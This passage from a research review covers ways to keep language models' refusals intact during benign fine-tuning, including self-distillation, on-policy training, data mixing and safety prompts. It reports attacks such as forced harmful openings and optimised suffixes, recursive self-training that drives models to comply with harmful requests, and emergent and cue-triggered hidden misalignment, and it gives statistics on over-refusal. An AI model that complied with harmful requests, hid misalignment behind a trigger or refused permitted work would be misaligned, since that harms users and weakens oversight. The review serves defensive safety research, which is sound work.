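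The opening words of the rewritten answers may matter too. The rewrites that Yang and colleagues printed for Alpaca and Dolly both begin with "I", as do Llama 2's usual refusals, while the maths rewrite begins with "Here". If refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens, training on answers that start with "I" should weaken refusals such as "I cannot" less than training on answers with other openings. Three examples are very weak evidence, but developers can easily check how their own rewritten answers begin.

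### A second look with a better safety test

The safety test in these experiments was crude. It counted an answer as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase, so an apology followed by harmful instructions would pass, and a harmless answer without such a phrase would fail. This could favour rewriting, which preserves the model's usual phrasing. It could also exaggerate how much training on GSM8K reduced safety, if the maths training made the model refuse in words the test didn't look for or give useless replies.

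Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LookAhead Tuning*, tested SDFT against their own method, again on Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 judged the model's answers to 330 harmful instructions. The safe rate was 99.4% before fine-tuning. Training on dialogue summaries (the Samsum dataset) lowered it to 69.1% with plain SFT and to 92.7% with rewriting. Rewriting therefore recovered 78% of the loss, close to the Dolly result.

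On GSM8K, the safe rate was 96.7% with plain SFT and 96.1% with rewriting, a difference of two answers. Plain SFT did little damage for rewriting to repair, which agrees with what Cao and colleagues mostly found for maths in newer models. The judge may not be the only reason this result conflicts with the earlier one, since this GSM8K run used larger batches and only about 350 updates.

Liu and colleagues also forced each answer to begin with three tokens of a harmful reply. In that test, rewriting recovered only 37% of the lost safety on summaries and 33% on maths. Rewriting seems to protect the model's ability to open with a refusal much better than its ability to refuse after a harmful opening.

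### Evidence from newer models

In one test by Yang and colleagues, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on OpenFunctions lowered its safe rate from 95.6% to 88.9%. Training on rewritten answers instead lowered it only to 92.1%, avoiding about half of the loss. With harmful strings added to the requests, the model trained on rewritten answers was slightly safer than the original model (96.2% against 94.8%).

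In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca without seeing the reference answers, then trained it on its own answers for up to five passes. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the resulting models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests.

The models trained on their own answers complied with far fewer unsafe requests than those trained on the original answers. On Dolly, the model was safer after one pass than before fine-tuning, but with enough passes it became slightly less safe than before fine-tuning.

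This is good evidence that the content or style of the answers causes most of the damage, since the questions, number of examples and training settings were the same. It is weaker evidence for SDFT as a remedy, because a model learns almost nothing new from answers it could already give. A useful rewrite has to keep something from the reference answer, and that could bring back the damage.

In the same experiments, the Llama model complied with between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests after four passes over the original Dolly answers, depending on the random seed. A five-point recovery in a single run, like the one on GSM8K, is therefore weak evidence that rewriting helped.

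### Does it help to train on the model's own text?

SDFT's premise is that on-policy data cause less forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested this most directly by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. They trained four models on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They then measured the average drop in accuracy across the other two tasks, harder maths and two safety sets.

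In the SFT runs, the model imitated correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the reinforcement learning runs, it received a reward of 1 for each correct answer it generated. Each cell gives the gain on the target task, then the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop means the model improved on those other tasks on average.

| Model and target task | SFT on a larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
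|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in several ways, so the team removed some of these differences in turn. Dropping the KL penalty had little effect, except for Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that does not compare answers with one another learned less but forgot almost as little as those trained with the original algorithm. This left the on-policy data as the most likely cause of the reduced forgetting.

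The theoretical explanation is that SFT and reinforcement learning minimise KL divergence in opposite directions. If π* is the ideal model and π the one in training, SFT minimises KL(π*‖π), which forces π to cover every target answer even if it has to take probability from old behaviour. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π*), which only requires the answers π gives to be good. In a simulation with one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, SFT lost 12 points of overlap with the old curve as it learned the new one, while reinforcement learning lost almost none. But when the simulated model had only a single curve, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT (70 points against 64). The benefit therefore depends on the model being able to keep old and new behaviour separate, and nobody has shown that models separate refusing and answering in this way.

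They found that training a model on its own answers does not prevent forgetting if it writes them only once, before training. This raises doubts about SDFT, which also collects its answers once. As training changes the model, those answers become less like what it would now write, so the data become less on-policy. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then never reached the same accuracy on the task, even with more passes over the data.

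Two other studies found similar results. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that SFT on answers the model wrote while seeing the reference answer beat plain SFT on the tool task, but did worse than a method that generates new answers throughout training. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar comparison on programming problems, where training on answers collected in advance also caused more forgetting. Neither comparison measured refusals.

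The method from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues is, confusingly, also called SDFT. At each step the model writes an answer without the reference, and the training minimises

KL(p_θ(· | x) ‖ p(· | x, y)),

the divergence between its predictions and those of a copy that can see the reference. This changes the objective, and training took about four times as long as plain SFT.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on safety training. Over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when checked responses from the model itself replaced outside responses in the training data.

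### Reinforcement learning and refusals

Researchers at Amazon measured whether reinforcement learning preserves refusals as well as general ability. Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards only correct ones. The training maximises

E[reward] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after this kind of training. For models trained with SFT, it rose by 24.8 points.

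The comparison changes the training method as well as the data. The SFT models were s1.1-32B and OpenThinker, two public reasoning models trained to imitate long written solutions. Most of the reinforcement learning models were trained on short maths problems, and one on programming. Three of the six also started from base models, so they had fewer refusals to lose. The result is encouraging for anyone who can use reinforcement learning, but it does not show how much of the difference came from on-policy data.

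Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that safety need not decline. Let g be the chance that a line of reasoning leads to a correct answer, and s the chance that it leads to a safe one. The ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each line by w = exp(g/β), up to a constant, and the change in safety is at most

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w],

with both quantities computed over the original model's answers. If correctness and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

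The proof's weakness is that it finds the best behaviour for each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every prompt. Benign fine-tuning does harm through those shared weights, as when training on recipes changes the model's response to a request for a weapon. The proof rules out harm from a reward that favours unsafe answers, but not harm from shared weights, which is the main concern here.

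### When the rewriter changes too

Repeatedly having the latest version of a model write new training answers, to replace ones that have gone stale, can destroy the model's refusals even if every answer it starts from is safe. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang showed this in October 2026 in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*.

They used 20 harmful prompts, all of which the original models refused or answered safely. A "teacher" saw each prompt with a harmless remark f attached, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". A "student", which was the same model without the remark, learned to match the teacher's predictions by minimising

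KL(p_n(· | x, f) ‖ p_θ(· | x)).

After each update, the student became the next teacher, p_{n+1}. With "Excellent" as the remark, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3-14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4-14B. Qwen reached 97% after about 120 updates. These figures are close to the worst case because the team chose the stage of training at which compliance peaked on a separate set of prompts. Maths and instruction-following scores hardly changed, so an ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the damage.

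The team tentatively suggests that the remark slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens, and that these shifts add up with repetition. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with a probability of 1%, and each round raises the log-odds of doing so by 0.5. The probability is 1.6% after one round and 60% after ten. The measured changes were largest in the opening tokens, which fits this explanation. But it does not explain why the shift should favour compliance, since both remarks lowered compliance in the original models or left it about the same.

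SDFT avoids the main contributor to this failure because its rewriter never changes. Compliance did not rise when Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the teacher fixed, or when they ran SFT on the original teacher's safe answers. SDFT also rewrites answers to the developer's own task prompts and gives the model a relevant reference answer, whereas the loop trained repeatedly on harmful requests and used an irrelevant remark in place of the reference answer.

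Even harmless prompts can weaken refusals. Randomly chosen ones did not, but the team was able to select some that did, using a gradient score that required harmful examples. With those prompts, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to 83% for Qwen and 70% for Phi-4. Within the Qwen3 family, the increase grew with model size and reached 64 points at 32 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues' results favour generating new answers before each pass, while the loop shows that small shifts can add up over repeated self-training. The two procedures differ because Chen and colleagues gave the model no extra remark and kept only correct answers. But a developer who reruns SDFT's rewriting step with the updated model combines fresh answers with extra text in the prompt, which is closer to the harmful loop. Ordinary task prompts make a collapse unlikely, but it would still be sensible to test refusals after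 every round, or to keep the original model as the rewriter and accept some forgetting.

### What rewriting costs

SDFT needs one generated answer per training example. For 15,000 examples with answers of about 200 tokens each, the model writes about 3 million tokens. This should take less computation than one pass of training, although writing tokens one at a time is slower than training on finished text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues report that generating answers throughout training takes about 2.5 times the computation of plain SFT.

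Checking the answers is harder than producing them. A program can compare the final numbers of two maths solutions, but answers to most everyday instructions contain nothing similar to compare. Yang and colleagues printed an example rewrite that explains how to slice a Python list. The reference answer is correct, but the rewrite states that `a[-2]` returns the last two elements, when it returns only the second-to-last. It also states that `a[1:3:2]` returns elements 1, 3 and 5, when it returns only element 1. Rewriting doesn't reliably remove existing errors either. One Dolly reference answer labels Tennessee a city, and its rewrite repeats the error.

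The most serious drawback of rewriting is that it can remove what the developer wanted to teach. In tests by Liu and colleagues, plain SFT on dialogue summaries raised word overlap with the reference summaries from 25.1 to 52.7, while SFT on rewritten summaries raised it only to 30.9. Rewriting recovered 78% of the lost safety but gave up 79% of the gain on the task. Much of this loss may be stylistic, because an accurate summary can score badly on word overlap if it is wordier than the reference. But style matters to a developer who fine-tunes a model to write terse summaries. Similarly, one OpenFunctions prompt asked for a single line of code, and the rewritten answer added an explanation below it.

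The evidence conflicts on whether rewriting improves maths accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that a model scored 34.3% on GSM8K after training on rewritten answers, compared with 42.9% after training on the original answers and 26.7% before training. Yang and colleagues found that rewriting raised accuracy from 31.9% to 34.4%. One possible reason for the conflict is that the rewritten example Liu and colleagues printed lacks the marked final line that ends GSM8K solutions, and a scoring program that relies on that line could miss a correct answer.

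Developers can also rewrite only part of the data. Yang and colleagues found that safety improved as they replaced a larger share of the original answers, so a partial rewrite might preserve some of the intended style but sacrifice some safety. Developers can instead leave the task answers unchanged and mix in the model's own answers to other instructions.

New facts may survive rewriting better than a new style does, because the model can copy them from the reference. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The model answered 89% of questions fully correctly after training with their changed objective, compared with 80% after plain SFT. This result supports learning from a model that can see the reference, though it doesn't test a one-time rewrite.

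The model also has to be capable enough to use a reference answer. On science questions, the same changed objective did worse than plain SFT with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but beat it by four points with the 7-billion model and seven with the 14-billion model. Even capable models had trouble when the data required a very different way of answering, such as writing out a chain of thought for the first time.

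## Mixing in ordinary instruction data

A developer who wants to keep the style of the task answers can leave them unchanged and mix in harmless questions and answers on other subjects. The added examples are meant to confine the change in behaviour to the task.

Suppose the task data consist of one-line answers to questions about engines. A model can fit them by learning to answer only engine questions in one line, or by learning to answer everything in one line. The ordinary loss is the same either way, because the data contain no other questions. If the developer adds a request for a letter, with a full letter as the target answer, the loss gains a second term, as it does with added refusals, and becomes L_task + λL_general. Answering everything in one line still lowers L_task but now raises L_general.

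Added refusals show the model directly how to respond to harmful requests. Ordinary examples contain no such requests, so they can protect refusals only indirectly, by preserving the model's general behaviour. They should also carry less risk of over-refusal, which can be severe. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B on three tasks in turn, adding 500 safety examples (350 refusals and 150 helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful) to each task's 5,000 examples. ASR ended 51.1 points below the original model's, but over-refusal on a difficult test rose by 53.4 points. They did not test ordinary examples alone.

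### Emergent misalignment

Most tests of general examples concern a different kind of damage called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

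A model with weakened refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, whereas an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. The two problems seem at least partly separate. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Fixing emergent misalignment may therefore do little to restore refusals.

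The most systematic comparison of defences is *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026). They used four datasets of subtly bad answers to innocent requests, containing insecure code and harmful legal, medical and security advice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each dataset with LoRA, for one pass over 5,400 examples. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

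### Four ways to choose the examples

The general examples came from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic collection of prompts and answers. The team added general examples equal to 1%, 5%, 20% or 50% of the number of task examples, with 5% being 270 examples. The simplest variant draws them at random.

Another variant looks for examples that a misaligned model would find especially hard to predict. For a prompt and answer d, the score is

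s(d) = [L_mis(d) − L_aligned(d)] / [L_aligned(d) + ε],

where L is the average loss per token of the answer. L_aligned comes from the original model, and L_mis is an average over several models that the team had deliberately misaligned. None of these had trained on the dataset under test. The developer adds the examples with the highest scores.

Suppose an answer has a loss of 0.8 under the aligned model and losses of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 under three misaligned ones, for an average of 1.2. With ε = 0.1, its score is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. A less predictable answer with losses of 2.0 and 2.4 has the same gap but scores only 0.4/2.1, or 0.19. The constant ε matters most for very short answers. A one-word reply with losses of 0.02 and 0.06 would score 2.0 without ε and rank at the top, but scores 0.33 with it.

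Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, which misaligned models seldom give. The team found that these refusals made the trained models answer general questions incoherently. A third variant therefore drops any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" among its first ten words.

The last variant picks prompts at random but has the original model write new answers to them. It resembles self-distillation, except that it leaves the task answers unchanged.

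The table gives the share of misaligned answers, then the share of incoherent ones, averaged over the four datasets. With nothing added, 18.8% of the 7B model's answers were misaligned and 18.1% were incoherent. For the 32B model, the shares were 30.3% and 7.7%.

| Model and added examples | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, random | 10.1 / 12.1% | 2.2 / 18.5% | 1.2 / 29.6% | 0.4 / 26.4% |
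| 7B, selected by loss gap | 11.1 / 13.6% | 2.3 / 17.0% | 0.5 / 16.5% | 0.2 / 16.8% |
| 7B, selected, refusals removed | 9.6 / 11.9% | 1.0 / 13.4% | 0.5 / 12.8% | 0.2 / 13.4% |
| 7B, model's own answers | 10.7 / 10.2% | 2.4 / 12.9% | 1.9 / 14.5% | 0.5 / 13.3% |
| 32B, random | 20.9 / 7.7% | 5.2 / 7.4% | 1.6 / 7.2% | 1.0 / 7.1% |
| 32B, selected by loss gap | 22.1 / 9.5% | 11.3 / 10.5% | 1.6 / 9.4% | 0.5 / 9.4% |
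| 32B, selected, refusals removed | 21.8 / 9.2% | 4.5 / 7.7% | 0.8 / 8.2% | 0.3 / 9.0% |
| 32B, model's own answers | 16.4 / 4.6% | 5.1 / 1.8% | 0.9 / 0.4% | 0.5 / 0.0% |

Even 270 random examples removed most of the misalignment. But on the 7B model, larger random samples made the answers much less coherent. Selecting examples or using the model's own answers avoided this.

Kaczér and colleagues concluded that selection with refusals removed works best, but this depends heavily on the 7B results. On the 32B model at 5%, selection did better than random mixing on two datasets and worse on two. Mixing in the model's own answers gave about the same misalignment there and far fewer incoherent replies. It also requires no misaligned models, so it looks like the better default for a larger model. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a point or so may be noise.

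### Mixing compared with other defences

The study also tested four defences that add no data, including the KL penalty on changed predictions. Another, LDIFS, penalises the squared distance between the internal states of the trained and original models at every fifth layer. A third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts.

Persona-vector steering works on the model's internal states. The team recorded the average state while the model answered under an "evil" system prompt, and subtracted the average under a helpful one. During training they added a multiple of the difference, e, to the model's state h at one layer:

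h′ = h + αe.

Since e already pushes the model towards bad answers, fine-tuning needs to change the weights less in that direction. The developer leaves e out when the model is in use.

The last column below shows the share of misaligned answers to held-out questions on the same subject as the bad data. Each cell gives the 7B figure, then the 32B figure, both averaged over the datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned in general | Incoherent in general | Misaligned on the trained subject |
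|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 / 30.3% | 18.1 / 7.7% | 35.7 / 44.4% |
| KL penalty | 1.6 / 2.8% | 1.3 / 0.0% | 19.2 / 18.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% / not reported | 17.8% / not reported | 36.0% / not reported |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.8 / 0.6% | 4.1 / 0.2% | 22.8 / 13.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 / 4.5% | 14.0 / 6.1% | 34.6 / 31.7% |
| 5% selected, refusals removed | 1.0 / 4.5% | 13.4 / 7.7% | 36.3 / 40.7% |
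| 5% model's own answers | 2.4 / 5.1% | 12.9 / 1.8% | 37.2 / 42.9% |

Kaczér and colleagues count a high figure in the last column as a success, because it means the defence let the model learn its training data and suppressed only the spread to other subjects. That makes sense for a provider whose customers want unusual but fairly harmless behaviour, but a high figure is a failure for a developer with contaminated data. The 7B model still gave harmful medical answers 52% of the time after training on the medical data with 5% of selected examples.

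The team then trained on three harmless tasks. In the operator task, which they invented, the model simplifies arithmetic with swapped symbols, so that "+" means multiply and "×" means add. In the Faroese task, the model picks out a phrase from a passage in Faroese, a language that is rare in training data. For the maths task, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with reinforcement learning.

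| Method | Swapped operators | Faroese questions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.3% |
| Ordinary training | 30.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 0.0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| LDIFS | 29.4% | 39.5% | not tested |
| Persona-vector steering | 34.9% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 34.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| 5% random examples | 28.5% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| 5% selected, refusals removed | 36.1% | 40.3% | not tested |

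Mixing in ordinary instruction data was the only effective defence that never badly damaged performance on a task. Persona-vector steering ruined the maths training, perhaps because reinforcement learning relies on the model's own answers and steering made good answers rare.

The KL penalty failed completely on swapped operators because it applied to the answers that had to change. The original model is almost certain that 4 + 2 is 6, but the task requires 8. If the original probability of "8" is one in a million, then at the study's setting of λ = 0.1 the loss and the penalty balance when the model gives "8" a probability of just under 0.7. Answers that require several such steps would often be wrong. By this calculation, accuracy should be poor but not zero, so something else in the training must have strengthened the penalty's effect. The Faroese task probably avoided this failure because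 the model already knew how to copy a phrase out of a passage.

All of these models belong to one family, and susceptibility to emergent misalignment varies a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only two of twelve open models. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular artistic tastes, which also causes emergent misalignment. They mixed in either ordinary instruction data, as 1% to 33% of the examples, or the model's answers to questions about itself. The answers worked better, but they compared the two on only this dataset.

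### How label-free is it?

None of the mixing variants needs harmful prompts paired with refusals. But WildGuardMix comes sorted into harmful and harmless parts, so a developer who uses the harmless part still relies on safety labels. An unsorted instruction set would avoid this but might include some harmful answers.

Selection by loss gap is much more demanding, because the developer needs datasets of harmful answers to train the misaligned models, rather than just a few hundred refusals. The computing is a smaller burden. Kaczér and colleagues estimated that scoring 10,000 candidates takes 0.7 hours on one graphics chip, compared with 80 hours for 100 fine-tuning runs. Their estimate leaves out training the three misaligned models, which would add about 2.4 hours at the same rate. A provider could spread that time over many customers, but for someone fine-tuning a single model, it would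 be longer than the fine-tuning itself.

Having the original model write the answers comes closest to being label-free, because it needs only prompts. If the prompts are unsorted, some will be harmful, and a well-aligned model will refuse most of those. The mixture would then contain refusals that nobody had to label or write, a possible advantage that no study here tested.

### Misalignment that hides behind the subject

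Correct answers on the same subject prevent misalignment much less efficiently than general examples do. Wang and colleagues mixed bad answers with correct ones from the same field, keeping the total at 6,000. Bad health advice caused misalignment when it made up 25% of the data, and insecure code did when it made up 75%. Fewer general examples are probably needed because they let the model easily fit all the data by behaving badly on one subject and well on all others.

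That explanation fits the high figures for the trained subject. It also implies that standard questions can miss misalignment that remains after mixing. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful everyday answers written by GPT-4.1. Even when 90% of the data were insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, and at most 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the misaligned shares were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the data.

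The cue can be much vaguer than a code format. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who doesn't know which examples are bad would be unlikely to think of testing prompts about fishing.

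Training on the helpful answers afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After training on 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding instruction, while the original model gave none. Dubiński and colleagues did not test the mixtures that Kaczér's team used, but they expect those to have the same weakness.

After benign fine-tuning, a model may similarly refuse harmful requests in ordinary conversation but comply when a request looks like the task data. If the task is to summarise dialogues, the safety test should include harmful requests written as dialogues to summarise.

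### What general examples preserve on harmless data

*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) provides the best evidence on harmless data. It used 9,600 short questions and answers to teach three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters new facts from biomedical or engineering texts. Ordinary training lowered their scores on five general tests by 28.1 points on average. Much of the loss came from the models' habit of answering briefly. When asked to write a letter in lower case urging a friend to vote, one fine-tuned model replied, "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

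To prevent this, the team had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions on writing, academic questions, maths, code and translation once, and saved the answers. Each training step then used equal numbers of task examples and saved answers. On the saved answers, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.25 kept the model's predictions close to the original model's. The average drop in scores on the general tests shrank to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts as well as before.

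| What training added | New facts learned | General ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.2 points | 28.1 points |
| KL penalty on the task answers | 14.0 points | 20.6 points |
| Rewritten task answers | 12.7 points | 11.5 points |
| KL penalty on the model's own general answers | 15.5 points | 2.4 points |

The same kind of penalty helped far more when applied to general instructions than to the task answers, because it directly protects only the kind of text it is applied to. Applying it to general instructions also worked better than Yang and colleagues' method of rewriting the task answers with the original model.

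Developers who cannot change the loss can replace the KL penalty with ordinary training on the model's saved answers, which works almost as well. Models trained this way lost 3.1 points, compared with 7.5 for models trained on the instruction set's own answers to the same prompts, so it is worth having the model write the answers. The weight of 0.25 corresponds to a mixture with about 20% general examples.

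The saved answers averaged about 340 tokens and the task answers 30, so training on equal numbers of each uses roughly twelve times as many answer tokens as training on the task alone. The ratio would be much smaller for tasks with longer answers.

Developers already use this kind of mixture. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a fine-tuned version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super whose training data included answers from the unmodified Nemotron and part of Nemotron's original post-training data. The report lists compromised safety among the kinds of forgetting that this data might prevent.

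It is still unclear whether general examples alone preserve refusals after harmless fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues did not measure safety, and Kaczér and colleagues measured only accuracy on their harmless tasks. Their best method for selecting examples also discards every refusal it can find, which improved coherence but removes the examples most likely to keep a model refusing.

The choice of general examples could decide whether mixing helps or hurts. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Alpaca and Dolly alone raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 points, so adding Alpaca's original answers to a set of maths problems might weaken refusals more than the maths alone would. Using the model's own answers should be safer, as it was in tests by Fraser and colleagues, and would also preserve the model's usual opening words. But if every added prompt is harmless, the model still answers every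 one, and the mixture could reinforce a general habit of complying.

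## Using different prompts in training and in use

A developer can also change only the prompt template around the questions and answers. Llama 2's template, for example, has markers at the start and end of the user's turn. A template may also contain a system prompt, which is a standing instruction from the developer. A system prompt that instructs the model to avoid harmful answers is called a safety prompt.

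The model's answer depends on all of this text. If T(x) is the request x inside the training template T, fine-tuning minimises

L = −Σ log p(y | T(x)).

In use, the model answers according to p(y | T′(x)), where T′ is the template the developer deploys. Most developers keep T′ the same as the training template T, because a mismatch can hurt performance on the task. If the templates differ, the training loss contains no term for T′. The model uses the same weights under both, so much of what it learned under T carries over. But a habit it associates with T, such as answering everything immediately, may appear less often under T′. Using different templates works as a remedy if the task skill carries over better than the damage to refusals does.

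### Pure Tuning, Safe Testing

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning a model without a safety prompt and then deploying it with one, a strategy they called "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" (PTST). They trained a separate copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat with each of several prompt templates, for six passes over GSM8K's maths problems, and tested each copy with all the templates.

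AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful instructions, revealed little of the safety lost in fine-tuning. A model trained and used with the plain template had an ASR of only 0.26% on it. The team therefore wrote DirectHarm4, which has 100 plainly worded requests on each of four subjects: malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. The same model's ASR on this set was 11.00%. The team chose these subjects because fine-tuned models answered such requests most readily, so ASRs on DirectHarm4 are higher than they would be on a broader set of requests.

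Each cell in the table gives accuracy on GSM8K, then attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4. The plain template has little more than the turn markers, the Alpaca template adds a stock introduction and headings, and the safety template adds Meta's recommended safety prompt.

| Template in training | Plain in use | Alpaca in use | Safety in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.32 / 2.75% | 20.62 / 4.75% | 6.52 / 0.00% |
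| Plain | 33.39 / 11.00% | 24.74 / 20.50% | 30.00 / 1.08% |
| Alpaca | 15.57 / 8.08% | 33.08 / 46.42% | 21.76 / 1.00% |
| Safety | 31.59 / 6.83% | 31.01 / 18.92% | 33.51 / 18.08% |

With the plain template in both training and use, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 20.32% to 33.39% and the attack success rate (ASR) from 2.75% to 11.00%. With the safety prompt in both, ASR rose from 0% to 18.08%. With the safety prompt only in use, the fine-tuned model had an ASR of 1.08% and an accuracy of 30.00%. That accuracy is 3.39 points lower than with the plain template throughout, a loss of about a quarter of what fine-tuning had gained.

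Using different templates in training and in use is not enough by itself to keep a model safe. The model trained with the plain template became less safe under the Alpaca template, with an ASR of 20.50%. The training template also affects how much accuracy a model loses under the safety prompt. The model trained with the Alpaca template lost 11 points, nearly its whole gain. The wording of the safety prompt matters less. A version that repeats the warning after the user's question did slightly better than Meta's prompt on both ASR (0.17%) and accuracy (31.26%).

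Lyu and colleagues do not claim to know why PTST works. One plausible reason is that a model trained with the safety prompt learns to ignore it, because it sees the prompt followed by a maths answer tens of thousands of times and never by a refusal. Training without the prompt largely preserves what the model had already learned about it.

Protection was weaker against requests with added strings of characters optimised to make the model comply. ASR on these requests was 36.67% with the plain template throughout and 15.00% with PTST, compared with 2% for the original model under the safety prompt. The team did not measure over-refusal, but the safety prompt cut the original model's maths accuracy from 20.32% to 6.52%, so it can interfere with harmless questions.

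### Other models and tasks

Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also trained Llama 2 on ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations, and OpenOrca, a large set of reasoning and comprehension questions. The last column compares task scores from using the plain template throughout with those from PTST. The ChatDoctor score measures similarity to doctors' answers, and the OpenOrca score is accuracy on a set of science questions.

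| Model and task | ASR, original with safety prompt | ASR, plain throughout | ASR, safety throughout | ASR, PTST | Task score, plain → PTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 4.50% | 77.25% | 48.00% | 19.00% | 51.25 → 51.55% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 0.75% | 22.75% | 27.00% | 4.50% | 72.71 → 72.40% |
| Llama 2, ChatDoctor | 1.05% | 3.05% | 3.75% | 1.50% | 0.846 → 0.846 |
| Llama 2, OpenOrca | 0.75% | 36.25% | 21.50% | 2.50% | 65.74 → 66.04% |

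PTST gave the lowest ASR of the three strategies every time, and the accuracy loss seen with Llama 2 on GSM8K nearly disappeared. The GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence about that loss, because fine-tuning had improved the model's accuracy by less than two points. Mistral still answered four times as many harmful requests as it had before fine-tuning. Removing even the turn markers from Mistral's training template reduced its ASR under the safety prompt to 5.75%, but also lowered accuracy by about two points.

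### Harmful requests written as maths problems

Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data may protect a model only against requests that resemble the ones in those examples. To test this, Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4 write GSM-Danger, a set of 100 requests that open like a GSM8K math problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous. In one, Billy works out how much beer to buy for his friends, then wants a post inviting them to a drunk-driving competition.

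They trained Llama 2 on GSM8K again with 2,483 harmful requests and safe responses added from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. With the plain template in both training and use, the added examples cut ASR on DirectHarm4 from 11.00% to 0.25%. On GSM-Danger they cut it only from 22% to 14%, compared with 4% for the original model. PTST reduced ASR on GSM-Danger to 5% without the added examples and 4% with them.

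The 100 requests are all for much the same thing, and the team trained each model with added refusals only once, so a difference of one or two points is not meaningful. The gap between 14% and 4% is more convincing. The added refusals were replies to short, direct commands, and the model apparently learned to refuse those but not a long word problem with a harmful ending. A safety prompt, by contrast, precedes every request, whatever its style.

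### A test on newer models

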